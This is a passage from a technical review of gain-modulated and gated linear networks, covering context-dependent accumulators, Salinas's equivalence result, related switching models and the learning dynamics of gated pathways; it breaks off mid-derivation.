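Context B swaps the two gains and gives the same sum, so the network is an exact accumulator in both contexts, at least in the linear approximation.

In context A, a pulse of size 1 first moves the activations to (1, −1). At the next step the units send out Dx = (1, −0.5), whose entries add up to 0.5, so the activations become 0.5m = (1/3, 1/3) and stay there. In context B the units send out (0.5, −1), whose entries add up to −0.5, so the activations settle at (−1/3, −1/3).

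In the activity form, the same pulse starts at Db = (1, −0.5) in context A and settles at (1/3, 1/6), which is D times (1/3, 1/3). In context B it starts at (0.5, −1) and settles at (−1/6, −1/3). If the output is the sum of the two activities, it changes by +0.5 in context A and −0.5 in context B. Further pulses add to the total, so the network accumulates evidence with opposite signs in the two contexts, which is continuous XOR applied to a running total.

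| | Activations, context A | Activations, context B | Activities, context A | Activities, context B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vector | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, −1) |
| Selection vector s | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Direction of the line, ρ | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| Eigenvalue along the line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lasting effect of a pulse | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

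An ordinary context input can produce these gains. A tanh unit has gain 1 at an activation of 0 and gain 0.5 at an activation of about 0.88, where its activity is about 0.71. The fixed point for context A is therefore (0, 0.88). At this point, the recurrent weights contribute 2/3 × 0.71 = 0.47 to each unit, so the context input must supply the remaining (−0.47, 0.41), approximately. Swapping these two numbers gives the input for context B. In the real tanh network, a stored value would also drift slowly because of the curvature that the linear system omits.

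### What depends on the coordinates

In this example, the context appears to change only the input when we look at the activities, and only the selection vector when we look at the activations. The network, the pulse and its lasting effect, nᵀDb, are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether D is grouped with b, as in nᵀ(Db), or with n, as in (Dn)ᵀb.

Normally, a change of coordinates would use the same matrix in both contexts, so an input vector that was constant in one form would be constant in the other. Here the matrix that converts activations to activities is D, which changes with context, so a vector can be constant in one form and vary in the other. The line attractor is also affected, keeping its direction in activations but turning by about 37 degrees in activities.

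The size of a pulse's effect also depends partly on convention. The table scales s so that s·ρ = 1 and keeps the length of ρ that the formulas give. Pagan and colleagues instead set the length of ρ to 1, so that s·i is a distance along the line. With that convention, the pulse moves the state by about 0.47 in activations and 0.37 in activities. The eigenvalue and the response of the output are the same in any choice of coordinates.

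The same split occurs in every rank-one network. In their supplement, Pagan and colleagues write the weights as W = αβᵀ. When the network is described in activities, the recurrent matrix is DW = (Dα)βᵀ. Its left eigenvector is β whatever the gains are, so the selection vector cannot change direction. When the network is described in activations, the matrix is WD = α(Dβ)ᵀ. Its left eigenvector is Dβ, so the context acts entirely through the selection vector. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) trained 100 rank-one networks of 512 units on the rats' task and linearised each around a slow point in each context. As in the activity description, the selection vector kept its direction, while the input vector turned towards it when the evidence was relevant and away from it when it was not.

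The choice of form has affected published conclusions. Mante and colleagues linearised their network in activations, where the input term is u in every context, and found that the context acted through the selection vector. With fixed input weights, this form of analysis can produce no other result, which Pagan and colleagues describe as "characteristic of the type of analysis, not of the type of network". The original finding may still be correct, since a network may well change its selection vector in activities too, but only the activity form can test the claim.

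The activity form is the better default because it lets the context alter both the input vector Du and the recurrent matrix DW, and because it describes firing rates, which most recordings measure. But it gives a real test only when the connectivity has rank two or more, because in a rank-one network the algebra determines the result in advance here too.

In the two-unit network, each unit receives exactly the same signal in both contexts, and the contexts differ only in how strongly the units respond. When Du changes, it is therefore correct to say that "the input changed" as a description of the activities, but this doesn't imply that an earlier stage filtered the evidence. The division of a context's effect into input modulation and selection vector modulation depends on the choice of coordinates in the same way.

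## What a gain-modulated linear network is and what it can compute

A gain-modulated linear network consists of linear units with fixed weights, and each unit has a gain for every context. Linearising a trained network context by context gives a network of this form. The gains may come from the slopes of a nonlinear curve, from a chemical signal or from a second network, and the mathematics is the same in each case. The idea of selecting a response by changing gains is older than the name, which comes from Ludwig Hruza and Srdjan Ostojic. Their poster "Gain-modulated linear networks: a tractable framework for context-dependent computations" appears in *Poster Session 2* (2026) of COSYNE, a yearly conference on computational neuroscience.

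### Fixed parts in changing proportions

With one layer of units, the output in context c is

y = A(c)u, with A(c) = W_out D(c) W_in

Here W_in holds the input weights, W_out the output weights and D(c) the gains. Written out unit by unit, the map is a sum:

A(c) = d₁(c) a₁b₁ᵀ + d₂(c) a₂b₂ᵀ + … + d_N(c) a_N b_Nᵀ

Unit k reads the input through the weights bₖ and drives the outputs through the weights aₖ, so each product aₖbₖᵀ is a fixed rank-one map. The context only sets how much each map contributes to the mixture.

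Multiplying a unit's activity by its gain has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by that gain. *GAIN* (2026), a paper on adapting trained models to new domains, uses this identity to present one operation as both a weight change and gain modulation. "Fixed weights" therefore means that the context can only scale all of a unit's outgoing weights together, not adjust them one at a time.

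Some systems have even fewer controls because whole groups of units share a gain. *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes an electronic circuit with physically fixed recurrent connections. A separate modulator sets a small number of gains, each shared by a population of units. In a linear network with shared gains, A(c) is a mixture of fixed matrices, one per population.

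With enough units, a network can produce any linear map by changing only its gains. If gains can't be negative, as with tanh units and rectifiers, pq + 1 units are enough for p inputs and q outputs. Each input-output pair has its own unit, which connects the two with weight 1, and the extra unit sums all the inputs and subtracts the total from every output. The gain of the extra unit lowers every entry of A(c) by the same amount, and the other gains raise the entries individually to the required values. With two streams and one output, for example, gains of 2 and 0 on the direct units and 1 on the extra unit give effective weights of 1 and −1. If gains can't exceed 1, larger fixed weights can compensate.

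A network with only a few contexts needs fewer units than this. It can reserve a separate group of units for each context, with as many units as the rank of that context's map, or one unit per context when there is only one output. But a single unit with a non-negative gain cannot reverse the sign of an input's effect between contexts, so continuous XOR needs at least two units, with opposite effects on the output.

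The network is linear within each context, no matter how many units it has. It can be nonlinear across contexts because the gains can be any function of c, and all of the model's nonlinearity comes from that function.

### Gains that act through feedback

In a recurrent network, the activities follow

τ dr/dt = −r + D(c)Wr + D(c)Bu

where W now holds the recurrent weights and B the input weights. If every eigenvalue of D(c)W has a real part below 1, a constant input brings the network to the steady state

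r = (I − D(c)W)⁻¹ D(c)Bu

When the feedback is weak enough, this equals the series DBu + DWDBu + DWDWDBu + …, in which each successive term represents the signal after one more pass through the recurrent connections. The signal is multiplied by a gain each time it passes through a unit, so the response is no longer a weighted sum of the gains.

A single unit that excites itself with weight 0.9 has a steady response of d/(1 − 0.9d) to an input of 1, where d is the gain. The response is 10 when the gain is 1, 4.7 when it is 0.9, and 0.91 when it is 0.5. Halving the gain from 1 therefore reduces the response elevenfold. It also makes the unit settle faster, with the time constant falling from 10τ to 1.8τ. If the product of gain and self-weight is exactly 1, the unit has no steady response and keeps adding up its input, as the accumulators for the two-stream task do.

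For recurrent weights of rank one, W = mnᵀ, and an input that arrives through weights b, the output nᵀr settles at

nᵀDb / (1 − nᵀDm) × u

The two-unit accumulator from the previous section has n = (1, 1), b = (1, −1) and gains of (1, 0.5) in context A and (0.5, 1) in context B. If we weaken its recurrent weights slightly, to m = (0.6, 0.6), the denominator is 0.1 in both contexts. The numerator is 0.5 in context A and −0.5 in context B, so the output is 5u or −5u, ten times what it would be without recurrent connections. In a third context with gains a tenth lower than those of context A, the output would fall by more than half, to about 2.4u.

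Gains can also change the rhythm of a network. If two units drive each other with weights w and −w, the eigenvalues of DW are ±iw√(d₁d₂), and the network oscillates at a frequency proportional to √(d₁d₂) as its activity decays. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) keeps the recurrent weights of a trained network fixed, moves the gains gradually from those of a slower rhythm to those of a faster one, and tracks the frequency of the dominant unstable eigenvalue.

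### Selecting an input without silencing any unit

The simplest way to use gains is to switch units on and off. But a network can pass an input in one context and block it completely in another without switching any units off.

Let two units receive the same input u with weight 1. In context 1 their gains are 1 and g, and in context 2 they are g and 1, where g is at least 0 and less than 1. Give the first unit an output weight of 1/(1 − g²) and the second an output weight of −g/(1 − g²). In context 1 the output is (1 − g²)/(1 − g²) × u = u. In context 2 it is (g − g)/(1 − g²) × u = 0. For g = 0.5, the output weights are 4/3 and −2/3:

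| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the first unit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gain of the second unit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution of the first unit to the output | 4/3 u | 2/3 u |
| Contribution of the second unit to the output | −1/3 u | −2/3 u |
| Output | u | 0 |

Both units respond to the input in both contexts, and neither loses more than half of its response. In the context where the input is blocked, their contributions cancel when they are added together.

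Two such units can also solve the two-stream task. Let the first unit read u₁ − 0.5u₂ and the second u₂ − 0.5u₁, keep the same gains, and set both output weights to 4/3. In context 1 the output is

4/3 × [(u₁ − 0.5u₂) + 0.5(u₂ − 0.5u₁)] = u₁

and in context 2 it is u₂, by symmetry. An experimenter who recorded from either unit would find that it responded to both streams in both contexts and that the cue changed its sensitivity by a factor of two. Nothing in that recording would suggest that the output ignores one of the streams entirely.

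### What cancellation costs

Cancellation works on the part of the signal that the units share. If each unit also produces random noise of its own, the noise doesn't cancel. Suppose that independent noise of variance σ² is added to the activity of each unit in the pass-or-block example. The output weights then give the output a noise variance of

(1 + g²)/(1 − g²)² × σ²

The noise variance in the output is σ² with full switching (g = 0), about 2.2σ² at g = 0.5, and about 50σ² at g = 0.9. The same noise is present in context 2, where the output contains no signal. As g approaches 1, the two contexts produce almost the same activities, and the weights needed to tell them apart grow without limit.

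Averaging over several pairs can make up for the loss. With n copies of the pair, each with its output weights divided by n, the noise variance falls by a factor of n. About 50 pairs at g = 0.9 are therefore as precise as one fully switched pair. Noise that arrives with the input doesn't require averaging, because both units receive the same fluctuation. The network passes this noise in context 1 and cancels it in context 2, as it does the signal.

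### Salinas's equivalence result

The two-unit example is a special case of a theorem by Salinas (2004), in *Context-dependent selection of visuomotor maps*. Salinas wanted to explain how the same visual stimulus can trigger different movements under different instructions. In the model, sensory neurons respond to a stimulus x according to tuning curves fⱼ(x), the context multiplies each response by a gain, and output neurons take weighted sums of the results. The tuning curves may be nonlinear in x, but if we treat the values fⱼ(x) as the inputs, the rest of the model is a gain-modulated linear network.

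Suppose there are K contexts and K populations of sensory neurons, all with the same set of tuning curves. The obvious design turns on one population per context, so that each can have its own output weights. Let ŵₖ be the weight that this switching network gives to a particular tuning curve in context k. A second network has partial gains instead, with gₚₖ the gain of its population p in context k. To produce the same output, its weights wₚ must satisfy

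w₁g₁ₖ + w₂g₂ₖ + … + w_K g_Kₖ = ŵₖ for every context k

These are K linear equations in K unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of target weights if the matrix of gains, with a row for each population and a column for each context, is invertible. Partial modulation can then reproduce any set of stimulus-response rules that full switching can. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the tuning curves, and it still holds if the output neurons apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sums. With noise, the equality applies to the average response.

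For two contexts, the condition fails only if the two populations' gains change in proportion. For example, if one population has gains of 1 and 0.5 in the two contexts and the other has 0.8 and 0.4, switching from the first context to the second halves the entire response, so context can't select anything.

Salinas concludes that with more than two contexts, the gains must also depend nonlinearly on context. If the context is a single number c and every gain is a straight-line function of it, α + βc, then each row of the table is a combination of the same two rows, one constant and one proportional to c. The table's rank is therefore at most 2, so it has no inverse when there are three or more contexts.

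This conclusion assumes that the context is coded as one number and that the network must be able to implement arbitrary rules. If each context has its own on/off input, the gains can be weighted sums of those inputs. Some sets of rules also need less than the theorem requires. For example, two units are enough to compute y = cu for every c between −1 and 1, if their gains are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2 and their output weights are 1 and −1. Both gains are linear in c, even though there are infinitely many contexts.

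Salinas also derived the noise cost for two contexts with gains (1, g) and (g, 1). It depends on how similar the two rules are. Applied to three simple cases, the formula gives:

| Effect of the input in the two contexts | Noise variance relative to full switching | At g = 0.5 | At g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1/(1 + g)² | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Passed in one, blocked in the other | (1 + g²)/(1 − g²)² | 2.2 | 50 |
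| Opposite | 1/(1 − g)² | 4 | 100 |

When the rules are the same, keeping both populations active is an advantage, because the output can average them. The penalty appears when the rules differ, which is when a network needs to switch. The formula assumes that all units are equally noisy, even silenced ones. If the noise variance is proportional to a unit's mean response, as it roughly is in many real neurons, the average over the two contexts increases by a further factor of 1 + g. (Salinas puts the saving for identical rules at one half when g reaches 1. That is correct for this second kind of noise, but for equal noise the formula gives a quarter of the variance.)

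### Simulated eye movements

Salinas tested the theory on the antisaccade task, in which a subject sees a spot at position x and must look either at the spot or at its mirror-image position −x, depending on the colour of a fixation point. The network had 60 gain-modulated neurons, half of which preferred each context. Without noise, its output was the same whether the less preferred context silenced these neurons, halved their responses, or changed them by random amounts, though the connection weights had to differ. Partial modulation required negative weights to subtract the activity from the other rule.

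With noise, the error in the direction of the eye movement grew steadily with the minimum gain g. Once g exceeded about 0.6, the error was roughly twice the error with full switching. Choosing the weights to minimise the total error, including noise, made individual output neurons much less variable but reduced the error in direction only modestly, and that error still grew with g. Partial modulation therefore reduces accuracy even with these weights, though at moderate gains a larger population could compensate.

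Partial modulation can also let a network handle contexts that were not used to set its weights. In a second task, the correct movement was to the position xy, where the context y was a scale factor of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Salinas compared two networks of 900 neurons whose gains never fell below about 0.5. In one, each neuron's gains for the five scales were in random order. In the other, each neuron's gain declined smoothly as the scale moved away from a preferred value. Both had a typical error of about 0.6 for stimuli at positions from −15 to 15, but only the smooth network could handle new scales. With weights set using 8 positions and 8 scales, it performed well on a grid of 31 by 31. Neurons that switched fully between separate contexts could not interpolate like this.

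The gain doesn't have to be an exact multiplier either. Salinas replaced the product of stimulus response f and context factor g with other combinations and recomputed the weights. Adding the two raised the error from 0.60 to 6.3, as expected from a linear combination. Adding them and then rectifying the sum, max(f + g − 1, 0), gave an error of 0.50. An ordinary unit treats a context input this way, so these networks don't need neurons with a special mechanism for multiplication.

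The scheme needs neurons for every relevant combination of stimulus and context, so K unrelated rules require K times as many neurons as one rule. If a colour, a sound and a recent event all signal the same rule, each would also have to produce suitable gain changes. Salinas speculates, without a detailed model, that an intermediate stage, perhaps related to attention, could map the many possible cues onto a small number of gain patterns.

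### Gains for a continuous range of contexts

Naumann, Keijser and Sprekeler (2022), in *Invariant neural subspaces maintained by feedback modulation*, trained a network that is close to such a stage. Its task resembles separating the voices of two speakers recorded by two microphones. Each microphone receives a mixture of both voices, and the mixture changes when the speakers move. To recover the voices, the network has to apply the inverse of the current mixing matrix, so its effective weights must change whenever that matrix does.

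In one version, the signals pass through 100 linear neurons to a fixed readout. A separate recurrent network uses the microphone signals and the outputs to infer the current mixture and set the neurons' gains. A few distinct feedback signals were enough, even though each spread over many neighbouring neurons. This fits the fact that a linear map from two inputs to two outputs has only four entries, which four independent patterns of gain can in principle control.

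A single linear decoder could recover both voices from the whole population, even in 20 mixtures not used to fit it, although no group of neurons consistently represented one voice. The gains in this version could be negative, which is unrealistic for neurons, but a later version with positive firing rates and gains also learned the task. The network needed time to identify each new mixture, and its output was wrong until then. It also failed on different kinds of sources and mixtures from those it was trained on.

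### How related models differ

Several other models combine linear maps with switching. They differ in which parts of the network change and what controls the change.

| Model | What changes with context | What controls the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-modulated linear network | One gain per unit | The context signal |
| Gated Linear Network | Each neuron's entire set of input weights | A fixed function, usually of the input itself |
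| Gated deep linear network | Gates on groups of units and on the connections between groups | The researcher, example by example |
| Switching linear dynamical system | The entire matrix of the dynamics | A hidden state, which the analyst infers from data |
| Network with context-scaled synapses | The strength of individual connections, in learned patterns | The context signal |
| Network with learned neuromodulation | The strength of each rank-one part of the recurrent weights | A second trained network |

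The first two have similar names. Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019), in *Gated Linear Networks*, give every neuron several weight vectors and a fixed rule for choosing among them. The rule typically checks which side of several randomly placed planes the input lies on, so a neuron with four planes has 16 weight vectors to choose from. Each neuron applies an S-shaped function to output a probability, and the next layer begins by undoing that function. For any fixed set of choices, the whole network therefore reduces to a product of weight matrices, which is a linear map, followed by one S-shaped function. But the choices usually depend on the input, so a large enough Gated Linear Network can approximate functions that are nonlinear in that input. In a gain-modulated linear network, by contrast, the gains don't depend on the evidence.

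Gated deep linear networks are closer relatives. In the version by Saxe and colleagues, a node is a group of neurons, and each node adds up its incoming signals according to

h_v = g_v Σ g_q W_q h_s(q)

where the sum runs over the connections q that lead into node v, s(q) is the node at which connection q starts, and the two kinds of g are gates on nodes and connections. With one neuron per node, no gates on connections, and gates that depend only on context, this is a feedforward gain-modulated linear network. Saxe and colleagues treat the gates as part of the dataset, however, so they can differ between any two examples, as they do in the four-pathway solution to XOR. *Flexible Task Abstractions Emerge in Linear Networks with Fast and Bounded Units* removes the need for a researcher to specify the gates by letting gradient descent adjust them together with the weights.

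A switching linear dynamical system is mainly a statistical tool for describing recordings. Its state evolves as x(t+1) = A_z x(t), plus inputs and noise, where the hidden variable z selects one of several matrices. These matrices can be unrelated, so for N units each additional context can add N² new parameters, whereas a gain-modulated network adds only N. In the activity form of a gain-modulated network, the recurrent matrices for two contexts are D₁W and D₂W, so each row of one must be a multiple of the same row of the other. An analyst can check this if the matrices describe individual units, but the proportionality generally disappears in a model fitted to a few summary dimensions of the activity.

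*Separating the what and how of compositional computation* describes a network similar to a switching system. Each inferred context has its own low-rank recurrent weights, input weights, output weights and biases. The network blends these sets according to the current probability of each context, so it doesn't have to switch abruptly when the context is uncertain.

Changing individual synapses gives a network finer control than changing the gains of units. Bulygin, Ferguson and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic modulation outperforms somatic modulation for rapid adaptation in cortical nets*, point out that unit gains provide only as many controls as there are neurons. Vedovati and Ching (2024), in *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, studied a form of synaptic control with few extra parameters. Their model multiplies the weight of the synapse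 from unit j to unit i by 1 + αhᵢhⱼ, where the numbers h are learned for each context. If H is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the recurrent weight matrix W becomes W + αHWH, which unit gains applied to W generally cannot reproduce.

Vedovati and Ching compared this with an additive context input to tanh units, which is how trained networks usually change their gains. The networks had to remember a point on a circle and respond according to the context. With the additive input, they needed up to six times as many neurons to handle the same number of contexts. However, the comparison used the error after 1,000 rounds of training, so the sixfold difference reflects both what the networks could represent and how quickly they learned it. Networks with both mechanisms saved few additional neurons but tolerated unclear context signals much better than networks with only one.

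In *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* (Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues, 2024), a small recurrent network controls a larger one whose recurrent weights are a sum of rank-one parts:

W(t) = s₁(t)ℓ₁r₁ᵀ + s₂(t)ℓ₂r₂ᵀ + … + s_K(t)ℓ_K r_Kᵀ

This has the same form as the sum for A(c), except that each coefficient scales one part of the recurrent connectivity instead of one unit. The coefficients lie between 0 and 1 and can change during a trial. In a simplified linear version, the activity along part k decays at the rate (1 − sₖ)/τ, so a memory persists when sₖ is near 1 and fades quickly when it is 0. Costacurta and colleagues note that the forget gate of an LSTM has the same function.

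They also tested how much such control can achieve with fixed weights. They trained the pair of networks on three tasks that required reporting an angle or its opposite, either while a stimulus was present or from memory. Then they froze the larger network and retrained only the small one on a fourth task, reporting the opposite angle from memory. The larger network had three rank-one parts, so three coefficients had to produce the new behaviour. The pair performed as well as an LSTM and an ordinary recurrent network, and considerably better than a low-rank network without modulation whose input weights had been retrained.

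A network can adapt to a new task by changing its gains instead of its synapses. In *Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses*, Capone and Falorsi (2024) built a system in which one network produces features z and another produces a list of activities w of the same length. The output is approximately z·w, so each entry of w, which they call a "virtual weight", acts as the gain of one feature. The second network changes w in proportion to the product of z and the current error, which is the update that gradient descent would apply to real weights. After they prepared the system on sine waves of five frequencies, it adapted to a range of other frequencies without any change in its synapses. In a classification task with two rules, a system of this kind switched to the other rule after a single error, whereas a network that relied on local changes to its synapses fell to chance after one error.

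## How gated linear networks learn

Training a gain-modulated linear network means finding weights that suit its gains. The mathematics is simplest when every gain is either 0 or 1, and such a gain is called a gate. A pathway is a route from input to output through groups of gated units, and it is open when every gate along it is 1.

Suppose the gates for every training example are set in advance. A closed pathway adds nothing to the output, so its weights don't affect the error and gradient descent doesn't change them. Each separate pathway is therefore a deep linear network (several linear layers in a row) that learns only from the examples for which it is open. Under suitable starting conditions, the equations that describe how deep linear networks learn have exact solutions.

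### The growth of one pathway

The simplest two-layer pathway has an input weight w₁ and an output weight w₂, and multiplies its input by a = w₂w₁. If the two weights start out small and equal, and gradient descent takes very small steps, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − va)

Here τ depends on the learning rate, s is the average product of input and target, and v is the average squared input. Both averages run over all examples and count those for which the pathway is closed as zero. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

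a(t) = (s/v) / (1 + (s/(va₀) − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

where a₀ is the starting value. The pathway ends at s/v, the least-squares answer for its own examples, and the time it needs is roughly proportional to 1/s. Growth is slow at first because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are small.

With many inputs and outputs, s becomes a singular value of the input-target correlation matrix. Each singular value measures how strongly a pattern of inputs correlates with a pattern of outputs. If the weights start out aligned with these patterns, the network learns each pair of patterns along its own curve.

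These formulas show how one pathway per context solves the two-stream task of Saxe and colleagues, in which each stream has variance 1/3. For the first pathway, the average product with the target is 1/6 for stream 1 and 0 for stream 2, and the average square of each stream is 1/6. Dividing the average products by the average squares gives the weights [1, 0], and the second pathway reaches [0, 1] in the same way. The two pathways are never open together, so neither affects the other's learning. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, each pathway reaches half its final strength after about 21τ, but only 3% after half that time.

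### Why shared pathways win the race

Pathways can also overlap, either by being open for the same examples or by using some of the same weights. Saxe and colleagues derived an equation for this general case, which they call the neural race reduction. For each input-output pattern, the strength Bₑ of a connection e between two groups of units changes as

τ dBₑ/dt = Σₚ B₍ₚ without ₑ₎ [S(p) − Σⱼ Bⱼ D(j, p)]

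The first sum covers all pathways p that use the connection, and the factor before the bracket is the product of the other strengths along p. S(p) is the input-target correlation over the examples where p is open. D(j, p) is the input correlation over the examples where j and p are both open, and j runs over all pathways to the same output. The bracket is therefore the part of the target that the open pathways don't yet explain. The gates appear only in S and D, so they affect learning only by giving each pathway its own dataset.

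A connection that belongs to many pathways has more terms in its sum and learns faster. Saxe and colleagues studied this with a routing task, which has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. On each trial, the network must read an item from one input group and report its features on one output group, ignoring the rest. The gates select the two groups, and a layer of hidden weights connects them. Each of the M² routes could have its own hidden weights, or several routes could share them. If P routes share, the growth rates of the input and output weights are proportional to √P/M², and that of the hidden weights to P/M². For M = 10, these factors are:

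| Routes that share hidden weights | Input and output weights | Hidden weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

If one network contains all these arrangements, the most widely shared one removes most of the error before the others have grown much. So gradient descent favours shared structure, even though separate pathways would fit the training data equally well.

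Sharing also lets the network handle routes it was never trained on. The input weights learn to turn an item into the same hidden pattern whichever group it arrives in, and every set of output weights learns to produce the right output from that pattern. In simulations, this worked reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with rotated images and permuted labels, using 1,600 routes for one image collection and 10,000 for another. But the network still needs the correct gates for a new route, because they specify where to send the pattern.

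The result also depends on small initial weights. Networks that started with large weights learned the trained routes just as well but failed on the others, because their random initial connections already gave each input group its own hidden patterns. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) applies the neural race to a network with two hidden units and shows that an imbalance between layers in the initial weights can lead the units to specialise.

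In the routing task, every route requires the same mapping from items to features, but the two-stream task requires a different mapping in each context, and the contexts can share only the average of the two mappings. An always-open pathway would learn that average with s = √2/6, or about 0.24, compared with 0.17 for a pathway that is open in one context. If a network had all three pathways and started from tiny weights, the always-open one would learn (u₁ + u₂)/2 first. Of the other two, one would then add half the difference between the streams in its context, and the other would subtract it in its own.

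### Matching a network of rectifiers

A rectifier also acts as a gate, but its own input weights determine when it is open. Jarvis and colleagues define a Rectified Linear Network as a gated linear network whose output matches that of a given rectifier network on every training example, throughout training. One always exists, because a gated network with the same layout can copy the on/off state of every rectifier at every moment. That copy is as hard to understand as the original, so Jarvis and colleagues look for a match with few distinct gating patterns.

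They first did this for XOR with the third input of ±Δ. One candidate has two pathways, one open for each class. Within a class, the first two inputs cancel on average, so each pathway learns from the third input alone, with s = Δ/2. The other has a pathway for each of the four examples. Each pathway can use all three inputs but learns from only a quarter of the data, so s = √(2 + Δ²)/4.

| Δ | s with one pathway per class | s with one pathway per example |
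|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The two speeds are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The error of the 128-rectifier network closely followed that of the faster candidate over a range of Δ, which explains why the network switched to a nonlinear boundary near Δ = 0.82. But the first candidate's gates already depend on the correct answer, since one pathway opens only for "true" and the other only for "false". The analysis explains how fast the network learns and which boundary it learns, assuming its units can find these gates.

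The larger task has eight objects and three contexts. Given one object and one context, the network must output the object's properties, some of which apply in every context and others in only one. The gated network that matched the rectifier network had four pathways. One was always open and learned the average response. Each of the other three was open in two contexts and closed in the third.

No pathway served only one context, and neither did any rectifier. A pathway that is open in two contexts produces some wrong properties in each, which the other pathways learn to cancel. Jarvis and colleagues also tested a gated network with one pathway per context, but it learned more slowly and did not match the rectifier network. With four and five contexts, the matching networks again had one pathway that was always open and, for each context, one pathway that was closed only in that context,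 so sharing increased with the number of contexts.

Jarvis and colleagues also argue that no other set of gates would reproduce the learning curve, but their proof has a gap. They show that a rectifier cannot open for object 1 in context 2 and object 2 in context 1 while staying closed for the other two combinations, because the two pairs of total inputs have the same sum, as in XOR. They conclude that a gate must depend on context alone or open for a single example. However, a rectifier with weights of 1 and −0.5 for the two objects, and 1 and −0.5 for the two contexts, is open for three of the four combinations, so the list of candidates they compared was incomplete. The close match in learning curves, sampled outputs and hidden representations is better evidence for the four pathways than the proof is.

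The exact learning curves require two assumptions. The matrices of input correlations and input-target correlations must have the same input patterns, and the weights must align with those patterns early in training, which they tend to do when they start small. If the first assumption fails, the equations gain an extra matrix and are harder to solve. The second assumption partly failed when Jarvis and colleagues added another hidden layer. The always-open pathway and the three pathways open in two contexts remained, but the timing of alignment varied among 100 runs, so the gated network matched the typical course of learning but not each individual run.

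Exact solutions need comparable restrictions even without gates. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves for how a linear network learns concept directions by assuming that the dataset is symmetric and the output weights are always optimal.

### Do given gates assume the hard part?

Learning linear maps is easy once the gates are right, so a theory that takes the gates as given may leave out most of what a network has to learn. In the experiments of *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020), the gates of trained rectifier networks held almost all the information the networks had learned. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) describes a rectifier network without biases as a set of linear networks with fixed gates, plus a trainable function that matches inputs to gates, which is the part a theory with given gates omits.

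Gates also usually change during training. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) studies rectifier networks whose gates are frozen while their weights continue to learn. These networks start out identical to ordinary rectifier networks but then diverge. Freezing the gates only after some normal training reduces the divergence, but by then the normal training has already determined the gates. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) instead keeps the gates trainable but makes them easier to analyse by computing them with a separate linear network, so that each pathway is open in a region bounded by flat surfaces.

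The neural race answers part of the objection because it predicts which of several gating schemes will dominate, but it doesn't generate the schemes. Jarvis and colleagues found theirs by examining a trained network, and they also describe a way to automate the search. They recorded which rectifiers were on for each example at many points during several training runs, then grouped similar patterns with a standard clustering method. With four clusters, this recovered the four pathways of the three-context task. The result supports their choice of gates independently of the uniqueness proof, but the method requires training the rectifier network first, so it can't predict the gates in advance.

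### Gates learned from a cue

Flesch and colleagues studied how a network could connect a cue to suitable gates. They trained rectifier networks to classify images of a blob by its horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other, with two extra inputs indicating the task. When the tasks alternated at random, ordinary gradient descent created the gates on its own. The weights from the two task inputs to the hidden units became negatively correlated, and about 20% of the hidden units came to respond to the relevant feature of just one task. This is consistent with the shared pathways in the three-context task because, if the pattern Jarvis and colleagues found also holds for two contexts, each pathway that closes in one context is open only in the other.

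When the networks learned one task after the other, no such gates appeared and learning the second task overwrote the first. The task inputs never change while a network trains on one task, so they don't help to reduce the error. Flesch and colleagues then set the task weights by hand, giving each hidden unit a positive weight from one task input and a negative weight from the other. With these weights, each task used different units, and the network no longer forgot the first task.

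To replace the hand-set weights, they alternated gradient steps with Hebbian steps, which strengthen connections between units that are active together. They used Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule that keeps the weights from growing without limit and moves a unit's weights towards the direction in which its inputs vary most. With two equally frequent tasks, the task inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (½, −½) and (−½, ½) once their mean is subtracted. In the blob data, these inputs varied more than any feature of the images, so the rule gave the two task weights opposite signs, as the gates require. The network then kept its performance on the first task while it learned the second.

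This method depends on there being two tasks. With three equally frequent tasks, the task inputs vary equally in every direction of a plane, so the rule has no dominant direction to learn. The balance between the two kinds of learning step also needed careful tuning. Longer blocks caused more forgetting, although doubling the block length still gave better results than training without the Hebbian step. The main limitation is that the network always received a correct cue, so the method explains how a cue can come to control gates, but not how a network could discover that there are two tasks.

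### Weights and gates learned together

*Flexible Task Abstractions Emerge in Linear Networks with Fast and Bounded Units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that receives no cue. Its output is

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x + …

where each gate c scales a whole weight matrix. The gates are now graded, and gradient descent adjusts both them and the weights. The tasks come in blocks, and nothing marks where one block ends and the next begins. The gates learn about 40 times as fast as the weights, and penalties discourage negative gates and keep their total near 1. The penalties don't force the matrices to specialise, since two half-open gates satisfy them equally well.

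For two tasks with unrelated targets, we can describe each matrix by two numbers, its strength on task 1 and its strength on task 2. Suppose that task 2 has just replaced task 1. The output is still (1, 0) and the target is now (0, 1), so the error is (−1, 1). Apart from the penalties, each gate changes in proportion to the dot product of this error with its matrix's strengths:

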